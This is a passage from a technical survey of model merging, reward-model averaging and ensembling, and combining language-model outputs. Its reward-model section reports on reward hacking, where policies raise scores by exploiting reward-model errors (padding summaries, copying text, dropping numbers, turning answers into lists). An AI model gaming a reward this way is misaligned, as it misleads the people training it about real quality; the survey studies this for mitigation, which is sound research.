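| Swahili | 67.0 | 69.1 | 70.5 |

The swap closed most of the gap in four languages and about a quarter of it in Chinese, and the models still reasoned in the target language. Every model had already trained on its target language, so this is not zero-shot transfer. The version trained only in English scored 74.3 on the French benchmarks but 38.0 on the Swahili ones. A current model can therefore transfer well to a language close to English without fine-tuning in it, but Swahili still needed training data.

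Lasbordes and colleagues chose the layers by testing different windows on the French benchmarks, so the French result may be slightly optimistic. The same window also helped in German, Spanish and Swahili, where they had not tuned it. In Chinese, it made about 60% of the reasoning revert to English, so they used a shorter window there.

The French model improved with middle layers from the English version but not with those from the German or Chinese version, so the improvement does not seem to come merely from mixing two models.

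## Do merged language models do better on tasks none of them was trained on?

A merged model might do well on a task that none of its source models was trained on. Suppose one copy of a language model is fine-tuned to summarise news and another to answer questions about stories. Both tasks require reading a passage, following an instruction and keeping to the text. If fine-tuning strengthens these shared skills in both copies, merging could preserve them while partly cancelling the changes specific to each task. The merged model might then beat the base model on a new task such as natural language inference.

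The base model is the most important baseline. If the merged model scores below its base on the new task, merging has done damage, and if it only matches the base, merging hasn't improved generalization. A tougher baseline is a model trained jointly on all the datasets.

### Adding and averaging updates

Task arithmetic adds λ times the sum of the task vectors to the base model. TIES first trims the small entries from each task vector. For each weight, it then sums the remaining entries, averages only those with the same sign as the sum, and scales the average by λ.

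The table applies both methods to two models with three weights each. The TIES rows keep the two largest entries of each task vector.

| | Weight 1 | Weight 2 | Weight 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task vector of model A | 6 | −1 | 4 |
| Task vector of model B | 2 | 3 | −5 |
| Task arithmetic, λ = 1 | 8 | 2 | −1 |
| Task arithmetic, λ = ½ (plain mean) | 4 | 1 | −0.5 |
| Model A after trimming | 6 | 0 | 4 |
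| Model B after trimming | 0 | 3 | −5 |
| TIES, λ = 1 | 6 | 3 | −5 |

Fine-tuning moved the third weight in opposite directions in the two models. The plain mean almost cancels these changes, while TIES keeps all of model B's change. That helps if model B needs the change for its task, but hurts if the change is noise. The TIES update also moves the merged model twice as far from its base as the plain mean does (8.4 against 4.2).

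### Eight experts and four new kinds of task

Yadav and colleagues ran 384 merging experiments with PaLM-2, a 2023 Google language model, in sizes from 1 to 64 billion parameters. At each size, they used the original model and an instruction-tuned version, trained to follow written instructions, as base models. They removed the tasks used in the experiments from the instruction-tuning data.

The researchers fully fine-tuned eight expert models from each base model. Three answered different kinds of question, and the other five handled sentiment, topics, summaries, paraphrases and turning structured data into text. The four new tasks, covered by seven datasets, were sentence completion, natural language inference, working out what a pronoun refers to, and deciding whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences.

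The table compares task arithmetic using all eight experts with one model trained jointly on the same eight kinds of task. A score of 1 equals the matching expert's score on the experts' own tasks and the base model's score on the new tasks.

| Base model | Own tasks, merged | Own tasks, joint | New tasks, merged | New tasks, joint |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instruction-tuned, 1B | 0.86 | 0.96 | 1.05 | 1.11 |
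| Instruction-tuned, 8B | 0.88 | 0.96 | 1.03 | 1.12 |
| Instruction-tuned, 24B | 0.92 | 0.98 | 1.18 | 1.18 |
| Instruction-tuned, 64B | 0.93 | 0.99 | 1.09 | 1.05 |
| Original, 1B | 0.39 | 0.87 | 1.07 | 1.10 |
| Original, 8B | 0.42 | 1.06 | 1.00 | 1.62 |
| Original, 24B | 0.46 | 1.20 | 1.08 | 1.51 |
| Original, 64B | 0.67 | 0.96 | 1.35 | 1.72 |

Merging usually helped on the new tasks. Yadav and colleagues report 64 average scores for each kind of base, one for every combination of size, merging method and number of experts. With instruction-tuned bases, 58 of the 64 scores were above the base model's and one was below. With the original bases, 45 were above and 16 below. The worst result came from a plain mean of eight 24B experts, which scored 17% below its base.

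The merged models beat joint training only at 64B with instruction tuning. In that setting, joint training scored 1.05, models merged from six experts scored 1.06, and models merged from eight scored 1.09 or 1.10, depending on the method. At 24B, task arithmetic tied with joint training and the other methods scored slightly lower.

Merging leads joint training at 64B because its gain fell less between 24B and 64B. The gain from merging fell from 18% to 9%, while the gain from joint training fell from 18% to 5%. Both may have fallen because the larger base model had less room to improve.

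Merging also lowers performance on the tasks the experts were trained on. At 64B, the merged model kept 93% of the experts' performance, while the jointly trained model kept 99%. Without instruction tuning, merging eight experts lost between a third and almost two-thirds of their performance, so a strong base model matters even more for keeping performance on these tasks than for improving it on new ones.

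Adding experts helped the two larger instruction-tuned models on new tasks. At 64B, the score rose steadily from 1.00 with two experts to 1.09 with eight. At 8B, the score for task arithmetic fell from 1.06 to 1.03. Yadav and colleagues suggest that merging more experts averages out more noise. Adding experts may also help because a larger group is more likely to include one trained on a related task. For example, choosing the right ending for a story resembles answering a multiple-choice question.

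Answer format probably explains less of these gains than it did for some of the interpolated models. Yadav and colleagues scored classification and multiple-choice tasks by checking which allowed answer the model gave the highest probability, so a model could not score higher just by learning to answer briefly.

The lead over joint training is still uncertain. Yadav and colleagues averaged results over three random choices of experts for merges of two, four or six experts. Only one choice is possible with eight experts, so the four-point lead comes from a single set of experts and one jointly trained model. The four merging methods agree closely, but they all combined the same eight experts, so their results are not independent. Yadav and colleagues also did not compare the merged models with the best single expert on the new tasks, or with an output ensemble.

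### Tasks that need two skills at once

A new task can also require a combination of skills that no single expert has. An example is solving maths problems in Telugu when one expert was trained on maths in English and another was trained on Telugu. Handling such tasks is called compositional generalization, and the layer-swapping experiments tested it for a few languages.

Tam, Kant and colleagues (2024), in *Realistic Evaluation of Model Merging for Compositional Generalization*, compared merging methods on such combinations in image classification, image generation and language. They tested every method in the same set-up because earlier papers had used different conditions and different assumptions about the available data and computing power. They also measured how much computing each method needed and how well it worked as more models were merged.

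Merging methods differ in the computing resources they need because some, such as Fisher-weighted averaging and RegMean, use data as well as the models' weights. Yadav and colleagues left out both because they would have needed too many resources for models with tens of billions of parameters.

### Twelve models from the internet

Yadav and colleagues trained all their experts with similar settings on clearly separate tasks. In *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models*, Hitit, Girrbach and Akata (2025) merged models that other people had published. They downloaded twelve fine-tuned versions of each of four instruction-following base models: Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 4B and Qwen3 8B. These included models for finance, Italian, theorem proving and smart home control, one that evaluates offers in the style of the television show *Shark Tank*, and several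 edited to stop them refusing requests.

For each base, Hitit and colleagues merged 15 random groups of 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 models, as well as all 12. They tested the merged models on 16 benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and common sense. The table shows the change from the base model in percentage points, averaged over all four bases.

| Method | 2 models | 6 models | 12 models |
|---|---|---|---|
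| Task arithmetic | −0.02 | +0.74 | +1.02 |
| TIES | +0.11 | +0.18 | +0.13 |
| Model Stock | +0.02 | +0.09 | +0.13 |
| TSV-Merge | −1.41 | −2.04 | −2.36 |
| Iso-C | −0.47 | −1.97 | −5.36 |
| Task arithmetic with Subspace Boosting | −4.52 | −0.37 | +1.07 |

Individual fine-tuned models scored an average of 1.11 points below their base model, and only a quarter of them beat it. But every merge of six or more models by task arithmetic beat the base, mostly by less than one point.

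The winning method, "task arithmetic", has a slightly misleading name. Hitit and colleagues divided the sum of the task vectors by the number of models and set λ to 1, which gives the plain mean of the weights, the simplest merging method.

The size of the updates explains much of the ranking. The task vectors of these public models were nearly at right angles to each other. The mean of twelve such vectors of equal length is about 29% (1/√12) as long as each one, so the merged model is much closer to the base model than the models it was made from. When Hitit and colleagues summed the task vectors instead of averaging them, accuracy fell quickly as the scaling factor λ rose.

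TIES prevents some of this cancellation, as in the example with three weights. Its accuracy fell steadily as λ increased, so Hitit and colleagues set λ to 0.1. At that setting, TIES barely changes the base model, which limits both the harm and the benefit of merging. Model Stock also stayed near the base model, because it shrinks the average update when the models' updates point in unrelated directions.

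The remaining methods split each update into directions of different strength. TSV-Merge keeps the strongest directions from each model and makes them independent. Iso-C gives all directions in the combined update the same strength, and Subspace Boosting strengthens only the weaker ones. TSV-Merge and Iso-C moved the weights several times further from the base than task arithmetic did, and accuracy fell. Subspace Boosting matched plain task arithmetic when merging twelve models but did far worse when merging two.

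Moving back toward the base model cannot explain the whole result, because a full return would only match the base model's score, and the merged models scored about a point higher. Either the experts shared some useful changes, or a small step in almost any of their directions helps. Hitit and colleagues could have separated these explanations by testing each single model with its update shrunk to 29% of its length, but they did not report doing so.

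The paper also claims that task arithmetic beat the best single fine-tuned model for three of the four bases, but its own figures cast doubt on this. For Qwen3 4B, it gives the best fine-tuned model's score as 54.5%, yet it also reports that 75% of the single fine-tuned models scored higher than that, and a quarter scored above the base model's 55.3%. The score given for the best fine-tuned model is therefore too low, and only the comparison with the base model is reliable.

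Not all of the benchmarks were new to the experts either. Judging by its name, one of the Qwen3 4B models was trained on MedMCQA, a set of medical exam questions and one of the sixteen benchmarks. So the study is better evidence about general ability than about tasks that no expert had seen.

### Why the two studies seem to disagree

Part of the gap between a gain of up to 36% and a gain of about one point comes from how the studies report their results. Yadav and colleagues give gains relative to the base model's score, while Hitit and colleagues give percentage points. The table converts both to relative gains for a plain mean of eight models with about 8 billion parameters each.

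| Base model | Gain over the base |
|---|---|
| PaLM-2 8B, instruction-tuned | 2% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2.8% |
| Qwen3 8B | 1.0% |

The conversion is approximate because Yadav and colleagues average the ratios from separate datasets, but the two studies roughly agree at this size. The large gains come from the 24B and 64B PaLM-2 models, and Hitit and colleagues tested nothing above 8B.

The experts also differ in how much they have in common. The eight PaLM-2 experts and the new tasks came from the same collection of datasets, which uses similar written prompts, so fine-tuning on any of these tasks could help with the others. A smart-home model and a theorem prover share much less, so averaging mostly cancels what they learned. Similarly, the plain mean of 958 public adapters for Llama 3.1 gained only about three points over the base model on 62 tasks.

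The choice of base model matters too. The largest gain in Yadav and colleagues' experiments, 36%, came from merging six experts built on the original 64B model, which had no instruction tuning and was weak on the new tasks. All four of Hitit and colleagues' base models had already learned to follow instructions. Most public fine-tunes of these models scored lower than the base on general benchmarks, so merging had to recover that loss before it could improve on the base.

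Hitit and colleagues attribute the poor results of the more complex methods to conflicts between unrelated experts. To test this, they merged three maths models and three medical models based on Qwen3. Combining all six worked almost as well on each subject as combining only that subject's three, so adding the other subject did little harm. But they compared the merged models only with each other, and the scores would also be similar if all the merged models had stayed close to the base model.

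### No damage on MMLU, but no gain

*MIN-Merging* (Liang, 2025) describes a method that avoids conflicts by changing the merged weights for each input. It first removes unnecessary adapter layers from each expert. A small extra network called a router then estimates which experts suit the input. The merged model takes the most important layers from the best match and adds less important layers from other experts.

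Liang fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on five language-understanding tasks, including MultiNLI and paraphrase detection. MIN-Merging averaged 89.9% on these tasks, slightly more than the 89.6% from using the model fine-tuned for each task. Liang then tested the merged models on MMLU, whose subjects, such as law and physics, have little to do with the five tasks.

| Model | Mean MMLU score | Change from the base |
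|---|---|---|
| Base model | 67.9 | |
| Plain mean of weights | 67.3 | −0.6 |
| Task arithmetic | 63.6 | −4.3 |
| MIN-Merging | 67.5 | −0.4 |

The table shows only that MIN-Merging and plain averaging did little or no damage. Liang presents this as evidence of strong generalization, but no merged model beat the base, so the table does not show that learning five tasks made the model better at anything else. It also leaves out the five single experts. If they also scored about 67%, there was hardly any damage for merging to prevent.

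Task arithmetic probably did worse because it moved the model further from the base. Liang used λ = 0.3. With five experts, λ = 0.2 gives the plain mean, so the task arithmetic update was 1.5 times as long in the same direction. If Liang kept that setting for MMLU, the extra length reduced accuracy about six times as much as the plain mean did. This fits the public-model experiments, where merges further from the base also lost more.

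MIN-Merging scores only 0.2 points higher than plain averaging on MMLU, and it uses more time and memory than a single model. In tests with a smaller Qwen model, it took 235 seconds rather than 195 to process the same data, and each additional expert increased memory use by about 1%.

### Choosing experts by benchmark category

*Souper-Model*, from researchers at Meta, takes almost the opposite approach to random merging. It uses a benchmark's own categories to decide which models to combine:

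1. Collect every candidate model's score in each category, and calculate how strongly the scores in each pair of categories correlate across models.
2. Find the categories that correlate only weakly with at least one other. On a leaderboard for calling software tools, different kinds of multi-step conversation had correlations of 0.96 to 0.98, but one of them had a correlation of only 0.07 with requests collected from real users.
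3. Pick the best model in each of these categories.
4. Try different weights for the chosen models in steps of 0.1, and keep the combination with the highest average score.

The models are merged so that each one's strengths in some categories can make up for the others' weaknesses. The table shows the accuracy of the resulting soups on tool calling, translated maths problems (MGSM) and long documents (∞Bench).

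| Benchmark and model size | Best single model | Mean of all models | Mean of selected models | Selected models, tuned weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, 70B | 78.56 | 68.33 | 78.40 | 80.68 |
| Tool calling, 8B | 72.37 | 69.80 | 74.01 | 76.50 |
| MGSM, 7B | 50.9 | 47.0 | 47.8 | 51.7 |
| ∞Bench, 70B | 27.44 | 27.44 | 27.85 | 28.00 |

The tuned soups beat the best single model each time, but these scores are not evidence of generalization, because the researchers chose the models and their weights using the same benchmarks they report. With three models, step 4 compares 37 combinations, including equal weights, and keeps the best one, so some of the gain is probably luck, especially the half-point on ∞Bench. The models combined for tool calling were also specialists in it, so the task was not new to them.

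*Souper-Model* acknowledges the problem. Its intended procedure is to choose models on validation data and save the test data for the final score, but the benchmarks have no separate validation data. The researchers could still have tuned the soup on half of the questions in each category and reported its score on the other half.

Benchmarks that played no part in the selection provide a better test. The 8B tool-calling soup weighted xLAM at 0.7, ToolACE at 0.2 and watt-tool at 0.1. It was tested on common misconceptions (TruthfulQA), following precise instructions (IFEval), difficult exam questions (MMLU-Pro) and long documents (LongBench).

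| Model | TruthfulQA | IFEval | MMLU-Pro | LongBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| xLAM | 54.2 | 28.5 | 33.1 | 24.4 |
| ToolACE | 53.3 | 67.8 | 34.1 | 30.9 |
| watt-tool | 54.1 | 56.0 | 34.2 | 22.7 |
| Tuned soup | 54.3 | 64.0 | 38.9 | 24.7 |
| TIES | 55.0 | 48.8 | 8.5 | 5.9 |

On MMLU-Pro, the soup scored 4.7 points higher than any of its ingredients, which is hard to explain by selection on tool calling. Its IFEval score was also more than twice xLAM's, even though xLAM supplied most of its weights. But ToolACE beat the soup on IFEval and LongBench, and its average over the four benchmarks was a point higher.

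The comparison also leaves out the Llama base model. Tool-calling training may have lowered all three models' MMLU-Pro scores. If so, the soup may only have recovered ability the base model already had. Leaving out the base model also made soups of image models look more robust than they were.

The TIES merge failed badly on some unfamiliar tasks. It scored about as well as guessing on MMLU-Pro and failed every multi-step conversation in the tool-calling benchmark. But its TruthfulQA score was the highest in the table, so testing it only on TruthfulQA would not have revealed these failures.

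## Do averaged or ensembled reward models hold up under distribution shift?

A reward model is a fine-tuned language model that scores answers by how much people are likely to prefer them. It reads a prompt and an answer and outputs one number. Its training data consists of pairs of answers to the same prompt, each with a label saying which answer a person or another language model preferred. Training adjusts the scores r so that they predict these labels:

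probability that answer A beats answer B = 1/(1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B)))

If answer A scores 2 and answer B scores 1, the predicted probability that people prefer A is 73%. A reward model's accuracy is the share of test pairs in which it scores the preferred answer higher, so guessing gives 50%.

Developers use a reward model's scores in two ways. Best-of-n sampling generates n answers and returns the one with the highest score. Reinforcement learning changes the weights of a second language model, called the policy, so that its answers score higher. This training usually includes a penalty based on KL divergence, which measures how far the policy's predictions have moved from where they started.

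Both uses create a distribution shift. The reward model learned from a fixed set of answers, often written by other models, but it must judge answers selected for their high scores. During reinforcement learning, the shift grows as the policy changes. Reward hacking occurs when the policy raises its score by exploiting the reward model's errors instead of giving better answers. Typically, quality improves at first and then falls while the score keeps rising. This shift is closer to a worst-case attack than a change to a new genre of text would be, because optimization searches for the reward model's errors instead of encountering them by chance.

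### Equally accurate models with different favourites

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, measured how much reward models disagree after such a search. They pre-trained T5 five times with different random seeds and fine-tuned each copy five times, which gave 25 reward models at each of three sizes. When scoring summaries of Reddit posts, one of the tasks, the largest models (3 billion parameters) had a mean in-distribution accuracy of 71.4%, with a standard deviation of only 0.8 points.

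Each model then selected its highest-scoring summary out of 64, and the other models scored that summary. The selected summaries averaged 2.88 from the model that selected them, 2.63 from models with the same pre-training and 2.35 from models with different pre-training. A random summary scored 0.67. The gain over a random summary was therefore 11% smaller when scored by models with the same pre-training and 24% smaller when scored by models with different pre-training. Reward models that share a pre-training run are more likely to overrate the same answers.

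### Averaging the weights

Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, averaged reward models in weight space:

1. Fine-tune a small PaLM model, from Google, to write summaries, and save checkpoints after 8,000, 10,000 and 12,000 steps.
2. Give every copy the same trained output layer.
3. Train ten reward models from these checkpoints on the same preference data, varying the data order, learning rate and dropout.
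4. Rank them by accuracy on shifted data and average the weights of the best M models.

A larger PaLM model supplied the preference labels. The training summaries came from versions of GPT-3, while the shifted test set had 92,000 pairs of summaries from several PaLM models.

On the shifted data, the weight average of two reward models was more accurate than its members were on average, and about as accurate as their output ensemble or slightly better. The gains were small. All accuracies for the pairs that Ramé and colleagues plotted were between about 75.8% and 76.5%, and averages of up to ten models stayed below about 77%. A single larger reward model scored 80.1% on the same data. Averaging two checkpoints from one run helped less than averaging models from two runs.

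The difference between averaging and ensembling was clearer when the team swapped 25% of the training labels. The averaged model agreed with fewer of the wrong labels than the ensemble did, by up to about six points, but it was also slightly less accurate on the correctly labelled training pairs. The two were similarly accurate on held-out in-distribution pairs, and the averaged model was more accurate on the shifted pairs by up to about two points.

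### Why averaging memorises fewer wrong labels

Ramé and colleagues explain this with a simplified two-layer network. The first layer detects features of the text, and the second turns them into a score. Each training run learns a given feature with probability p, and if it does, both layers use that feature.

An output ensemble averages the runs' final scores. A run that learned the feature contributes 1 × 1 = 1 and any other run contributes 0, so with many runs the feature gets a weight of p, the probability that a run learns it. Weight averaging averages each layer across runs first, which gives p in both layers, and multiplying the layers gives p². The two kinds of average differed for the same reason in the toy network with output a·b·x.

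Suppose 90% of runs learn that a good summary covers the main point, and 10% learn a quirk that fits some of the wrong labels. The ensemble gives these features weights of 0.9 and 0.1, a ratio of 9 to 1. A two-layer averaged model gives them 0.81 and 0.01, a ratio of 81 to 1. With L layers, a feature learned by a fraction p of runs would have a weight of p to the power of L, so more layers would suppress rare features even more.

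The derivation assumes that features do not overlap and that the number of models is unlimited. It also requires runs trained on the same wrong labels to memorise them through different features. That last requirement is plausible, since Zaman and colleagues found that averaging two models weakened a shortcut that each had learned through a different rule.

If every run learns a feature, p and p² both equal 1, so averaging keeps the feature in full. Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that if every reward model scores summaries mainly by length, their average probably will too.

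### What happens after optimization

The team used the reward models to train a summarization policy. The PaLM model that had supplied the labels also judged the results, so its preferences were treated as correct, although they only approximate human judgement. A policy trained with six reward models averaged together won 79.4% of comparisons against one trained with the best single reward model. Averaging ten models instead of six delayed reward hacking further but did not raise the policy's peak quality, possibly because the four extra models were less accurate.

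This effect is surprisingly large for reward models whose accuracies differed so little. Accuracy on a fixed test set counts every pair equally, whereas a policy can exploit one rare error repeatedly. But the 79.4% comes from comparing two chosen checkpoints, at 3,500 and 3,000 steps respectively, so it is not an average over training.

Two averaged models also guided the policy better than an output ensemble of the same two. Ramé and colleagues did not train a policy with a larger ensemble because of the compute required. The six-model average therefore beat the two-model ensemble partly because it combined more models, although it needs only one inference pass instead of two.

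### Mean, minimum or a penalty for disagreement

An output ensemble can do something that an averaged model cannot, which is to measure disagreement between its members. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compared three ways of combining the scores of five reward models:

- **Mean:** the average score.
- **Worst case:** the lowest score.
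- **Uncertainty-weighted:** the mean minus λ times the variance of the scores.

Suppose the five models give one answer scores of 1, 1, 1, 1 and 6, and give another answer 1.5 each. The mean is higher for the first answer, 2 to 1.5, because one model greatly overrates it. The worst-case rule ranks the second answer higher, 1.5 to 1. With λ = 0.5, the uncertainty-weighted score of the first answer is 2 − 0.5 × 4 = 0, which is also below the second answer's 1.5.

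The reward models had the same pre-training and differed only in their fine-tuning seed. Coste and colleagues used a larger reward model, with 7 billion parameters, to measure true quality in place of human judges. In best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 answers, the ensembles raised the final score over single models by about 30% with clean labels and by about 75% when 25% of the labels were wrong. These percentages depend on where the score's zero point is set. With wrong labels, the mean rule still led to reward hacking, but the other two rules did not.

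Reward hacking was harder to prevent in reinforcement learning, where the two cautious rules reduced it but stopped it only when combined with a small KL penalty. With a single reward model, stopping it required a penalty 20 times larger, which noticeably lowered the policy's final quality.

### Pre-training seeds help more than fine-tuning seeds

Eisenstein and colleagues reached a less optimistic conclusion using human preference labels. They compared ensembles of five reward models with different fine-tuning seeds against ensembles of five with different pre-training seeds. The table shows the percentage of the time that the best-of-n answer, the one with the highest mean score across the ensemble, beat an answer from the starting policy. A larger reward model judged the answers on summarization (n = 64) and helpful conversation (n = 32).

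| Size of each reward model | Summaries: one model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pre-training seeds | Conversation: one model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pre-training seeds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 billion | 68.5 | 70.0 | 72.1 | 72.7 | 74.1 | 75.2 |
| 0.8 billion | 79.2 | 81.4 | 85.0 | 75.9 | 77.6 | 79.2 |
| 3 billion | 85.3 | 87.3 | 90.0 | 77.9 | 80.5 | 81.6 |

Both kinds of ensemble beat single models, and ensembles with different pre-training seeds did better in all six cases. The judge had been trained on the same preference data as the reward models and might share their errors, so a separate PaLM 2 model judged the results for the largest size. Single models were again worse on both tasks, but the advantage of different pre-training seeds was statistically significant only for summaries.

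Spending the compute on one larger model is a strong alternative to ensembling. An ensemble of five 0.8-billion-parameter models needs somewhat more compute than one 3-billion-parameter model, but it scored slightly lower on summaries (85.0 against 85.3) and higher on conversation (79.2 against 77.9). One 0.8-billion-parameter model beat the ensembles of five 0.2-billion-parameter models on both tasks. The best ensembles also require five separate pre-training runs.

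In reinforcement learning, the ensembles reduced reward hacking but did not eliminate it. With the smallest summarization models, Eisenstein and colleagues weakened the KL penalty from 0.1 to 0.01, which let the policy move further from its starting point. Reward hacking then lowered the judge's score from −0.40 to −1.78 with a single reward model, from −0.39 to −1.31 with an ensemble that varied the fine-tuning seed, and from −0.37 to −0.82 with one that varied the pre-training seed.

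The remaining hacks were ones that all the reward models scored highly. About half of the conversational policy's answers became lists, compared with 8% in the preference data. Summaries doubled in length and copied more of the original post. A policy trained for factual accuracy wrote shorter summaries and left out numbers, presumably because a vague summary contains fewer claims that could be wrong.

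Taking the minimum score or penalizing variance cannot stop reward hacks that fool every model in the ensemble. If all five models give a padded summary a score of 3, the mean and minimum are both 3 and the variance is zero. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that the policy moves so far from the reward models' training data that they all extrapolate in the same wrong direction. These are the shared errors in the error decomposition, which averaging does not remove.

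Weight averaging is also limited to models that share a pre-training run, so a method like WARM can use only the less diverse kind of ensemble. Neither study compares an averaged reward model with an ensemble of models from different pre-training runs, so it is unclear how much this restriction reduces robustness.

### Newer tests of shared errors

Ensembles and WARM have become standard baselines. *The Energy Loss Phenomenon in RLHF* (2025) compares against five-model ensembles and a six-model WARM. *UMM-RM* (2025) proposes merging the specialised parts of a single reward model.

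The most direct recent test of WARM is unfavourable. *Alignment Tampering* (2026), which examines how reinforcement learning from human feedback can amplify a bias, compares WARM with two other reward models designed to resist hacking. All three gave biased answers higher scores than unbiased ones. Biased answers became more common during reinforcement learning with all three, but the increase was much faster with WARM. This may be because averaging removed the noise specific to each run and left a clearer preference for the bias.

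Current reward models make serious errors on answers designed to exploit their weaknesses. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open models, with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters, on pairs of a good answer and a hacked one. Their average accuracy ranged from 67.53% to 84.07%. On the hedge-stripping attack, a 3-billion-parameter model scored 21.43% and an 8-billion-parameter model scored 40.00%, both below chance. These two models come from different families, so even an ensemble that mixes families could score the hacked answers higher. The 20-billion-parameter model did worse than several smaller ones in most categories, so size alone does not solve the problem.

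### Moving a reward model back toward its base

Interpolating a policy with its earlier weights can reduce the alignment tax, but reward models seem to tolerate this less well. In *When In-Distribution Gains Fail*, Le, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained reward models on one preference dataset and tested them on others. They trained Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B with LoRA adapters, using labels from smaller reward models. They did not optimize a policy, so this is ordinary dataset shift without reward hacking.

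The team used base interpolation as a control for its own method. The coefficient α scales the LoRA update, so α = 1 is the ordinary fine-tuned model. The paper reports gains over the smaller models that supplied the labels, and the table shows these gains converted to accuracy.

| Model and training data | Test data | α = 1 | α = 0.75 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, HelpSteer3 | HelpSteer3 (ID) | 75.74 | 75.41 | 56.83 | 52.02 |
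| | Anthropic Helpful | 54.42 | 57.08 | 56.69 | 52.66 |
| | UltraFeedback | 68.69 | 69.21 | 53.88 | 48.50 |
| Qwen, HelpSteer3 | HelpSteer3 (ID) | 72.68 | 69.51 | 54.54 | 49.73 |
| | Anthropic Helpful | 59.39 | 55.43 | 54.92 | 53.69 |
| | UltraFeedback | 67.59 | 67.30 | 58.91 | 50.93 |
| Llama, RAIL | RAIL (ID) | 90.24 | 89.64 | 84.99 | 57.86 |
| | Anthropic Harmless | 71.06 | 70.56 | 66.14 | 55.00 |
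| | PKU-SafeRLHF | 95.66 | 94.42 | 91.73 | 60.47 |

Moving the weights a quarter of the way back helped only the Llama model trained on HelpSteer3, which gained 2.66 points of accuracy on Anthropic Helpful and 0.52 on UltraFeedback but lost 0.33 on HelpSteer3. The Qwen model lost accuracy on all three test sets, including 3.96 points on Anthropic Helpful, and the Llama model trained on RAIL lost 0.5 to 1.2 points. Moving the weights halfway back, which worked well for CLIP, lowered the accuracy of the two HelpSteer3 models on their own test data by about 18 to 19 points.

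This is probably because the base language model had never produced reward scores. Near α = 0, the network's internal features no longer suit the layer that turns them into a score, so accuracy falls toward 50%. RoBERTa has the same problem with classifier layers, though Llama and Qwen can judge answers when prompted.

Limiting the change during training worked better. Le and colleagues added a penalty for moving the final layer's activations away from the base model's. The Llama model trained on HelpSteer3 then scored 77.60% on that dataset, 61.15% on Anthropic Helpful and 71.82% on UltraFeedback. They chose the penalty's strength in this same setting, so these scores may overstate its benefit. With the same penalty strength, the Qwen model gained 3.4 points on HelpSteer3 and 4.5 on UltraFeedback but lost 2.6 on Anthropic Helpful.

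Much of the remaining loss comes from differences between the datasets. Even with correct labels, reward models trained on one dataset scored an average of 5.22 points lower on a second dataset than models trained on the second. Replacing the correct labels with those of a smaller model lowered scores by only another 1.15 points under ordinary training. The datasets differ in their prompts and answers, but also in how annotators judged the answers, and averaging models that all learned one set of preferences cannot teach the resulting model a different set.

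## When is it worth running several language models and combining their outputs?

Combining classifiers or reward models is simple because every model scores the same short list of options, such as the three labels in natural language inference. Text generators are harder to combine because they can write infinitely many answers, and they write them one token at a time.

Two generators may also split text differently. If one treats "unhappy" as a single token and another as "un" followed by "happy", their next-token probabilities refer to different pieces of text. One remedy is to convert both models' predictions to probabilities over bytes, the units in which computers store text, by adding up the probabilities of all token sequences that spell the same bytes.

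Averaging next-token probabilities does not give the average distribution over whole answers, even when the models use the same tokens. Suppose two models answer a question with a two-token city name. The table gives each answer's probability in percent.

| Answer | Model 1 | Model 2 | Average of whole answers | Average taken token by token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Diego | 90 | 0 | 45 | 25 |
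| San Jose | 0 | 10 | 5 | 25 |
| New York | 10 | 90 | 50 | 50 |

The token-by-token average and the exact average of the two models both start with "San" half the time. After "San", model 1 always continues with "Diego" and model 2 with "Jose", so the token-by-token average gives each a 50% probability. The exact average weights each model's continuation by the probability that model gave to the text so far. Because model 2 rarely starts with "San", the exact average gives "Diego" 90% and "Jose" 10%.

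### Products beat averages when answers are sampled

Chan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Ensembling Language Models with Sequential Monte Carlo*, compared a family of rules for combining the probabilities p₁ to pₖ that k models give to a whole answer x:

P(x) = (1/Z) × [w₁p₁(x)^τ + … + wₖpₖ(x)^τ]^(1/τ)

The weights w add up to 1, and Z makes the combined probabilities add up to 1. With τ = 1, the formula gives the ordinary weighted average. As τ approaches 0, it becomes a weighted product, and as τ goes to −∞ or +∞, it becomes the lowest or highest of the models' probabilities. The product and the minimum favour answers on which the models agree, because they give zero to any answer to which one model gives zero probability.

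Suppose two models each assign the right answer a probability of 60%. Their outputs can be combined by averaging the probabilities or by taking the geometric mean, which multiplies them, takes the square root and rescales the results to sum to 1. If each model puts its other 40% on a different wrong answer, the geometric mean gives the right answer 100%, while the average leaves it at 60%. If both put it on the same wrong answer, both methods give 60%. The geometric mean therefore improves on the average only when the models' errors differ.

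Averaging several models' probabilities for whole answers and sampling from the result is the same as picking a model at random and letting it write the entire answer. The expected accuracy is the weighted mean of the models' accuracies, so it cannot exceed that of the best model. This limit does not apply when the system outputs the most probable answer, as classifiers do. For example, if model 1 assigns probabilities of 90% and 40% to the right answers to two yes-or-no questions, and model 2 assigns 40% and 90%, each model's top answer is right on only one question. The average assigns 65% to the right answer on each question, so its top answer is right on both.

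Products are hard to sample from. In the city example, New York is the only answer both models allow, yet a token-by-token product starts with "San" half the time and then finds no continuation that both accept. Sequential Monte Carlo reduces this problem in four steps:

1. Start several partial answers at once. Chan and colleagues mostly used ten.
2. Extend each one by a token, or by a byte if the models' tokens differ.
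3. Give each a weight that corrects for the difference between its probability under the chosen rule and the probability of generating it this way.
4. When the weights become uneven, copy the heavier partial answers and drop the lighter ones. Continue until all are complete.

The team tested the method on writing database queries, school maths (GSM8K), sorting words, MMLU and producing data in a required format (JSON), with 100 examples per task. They mostly combined two prompts for the same model. The table averages their results over Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Phi-4. "Better prompt" means the prompt with the higher test score for each model.

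| Task | Better prompt | Average | Product | Minimum | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 25.6 | 24.8 | 28.5 | 29.4 | 23.5 |
| Database queries | 42.6 | 41.8 | 44.6 | 44.9 | 40.8 |
| JSON | 89.9 | 89.5 | 90.5 | 91.2 | 88.6 |
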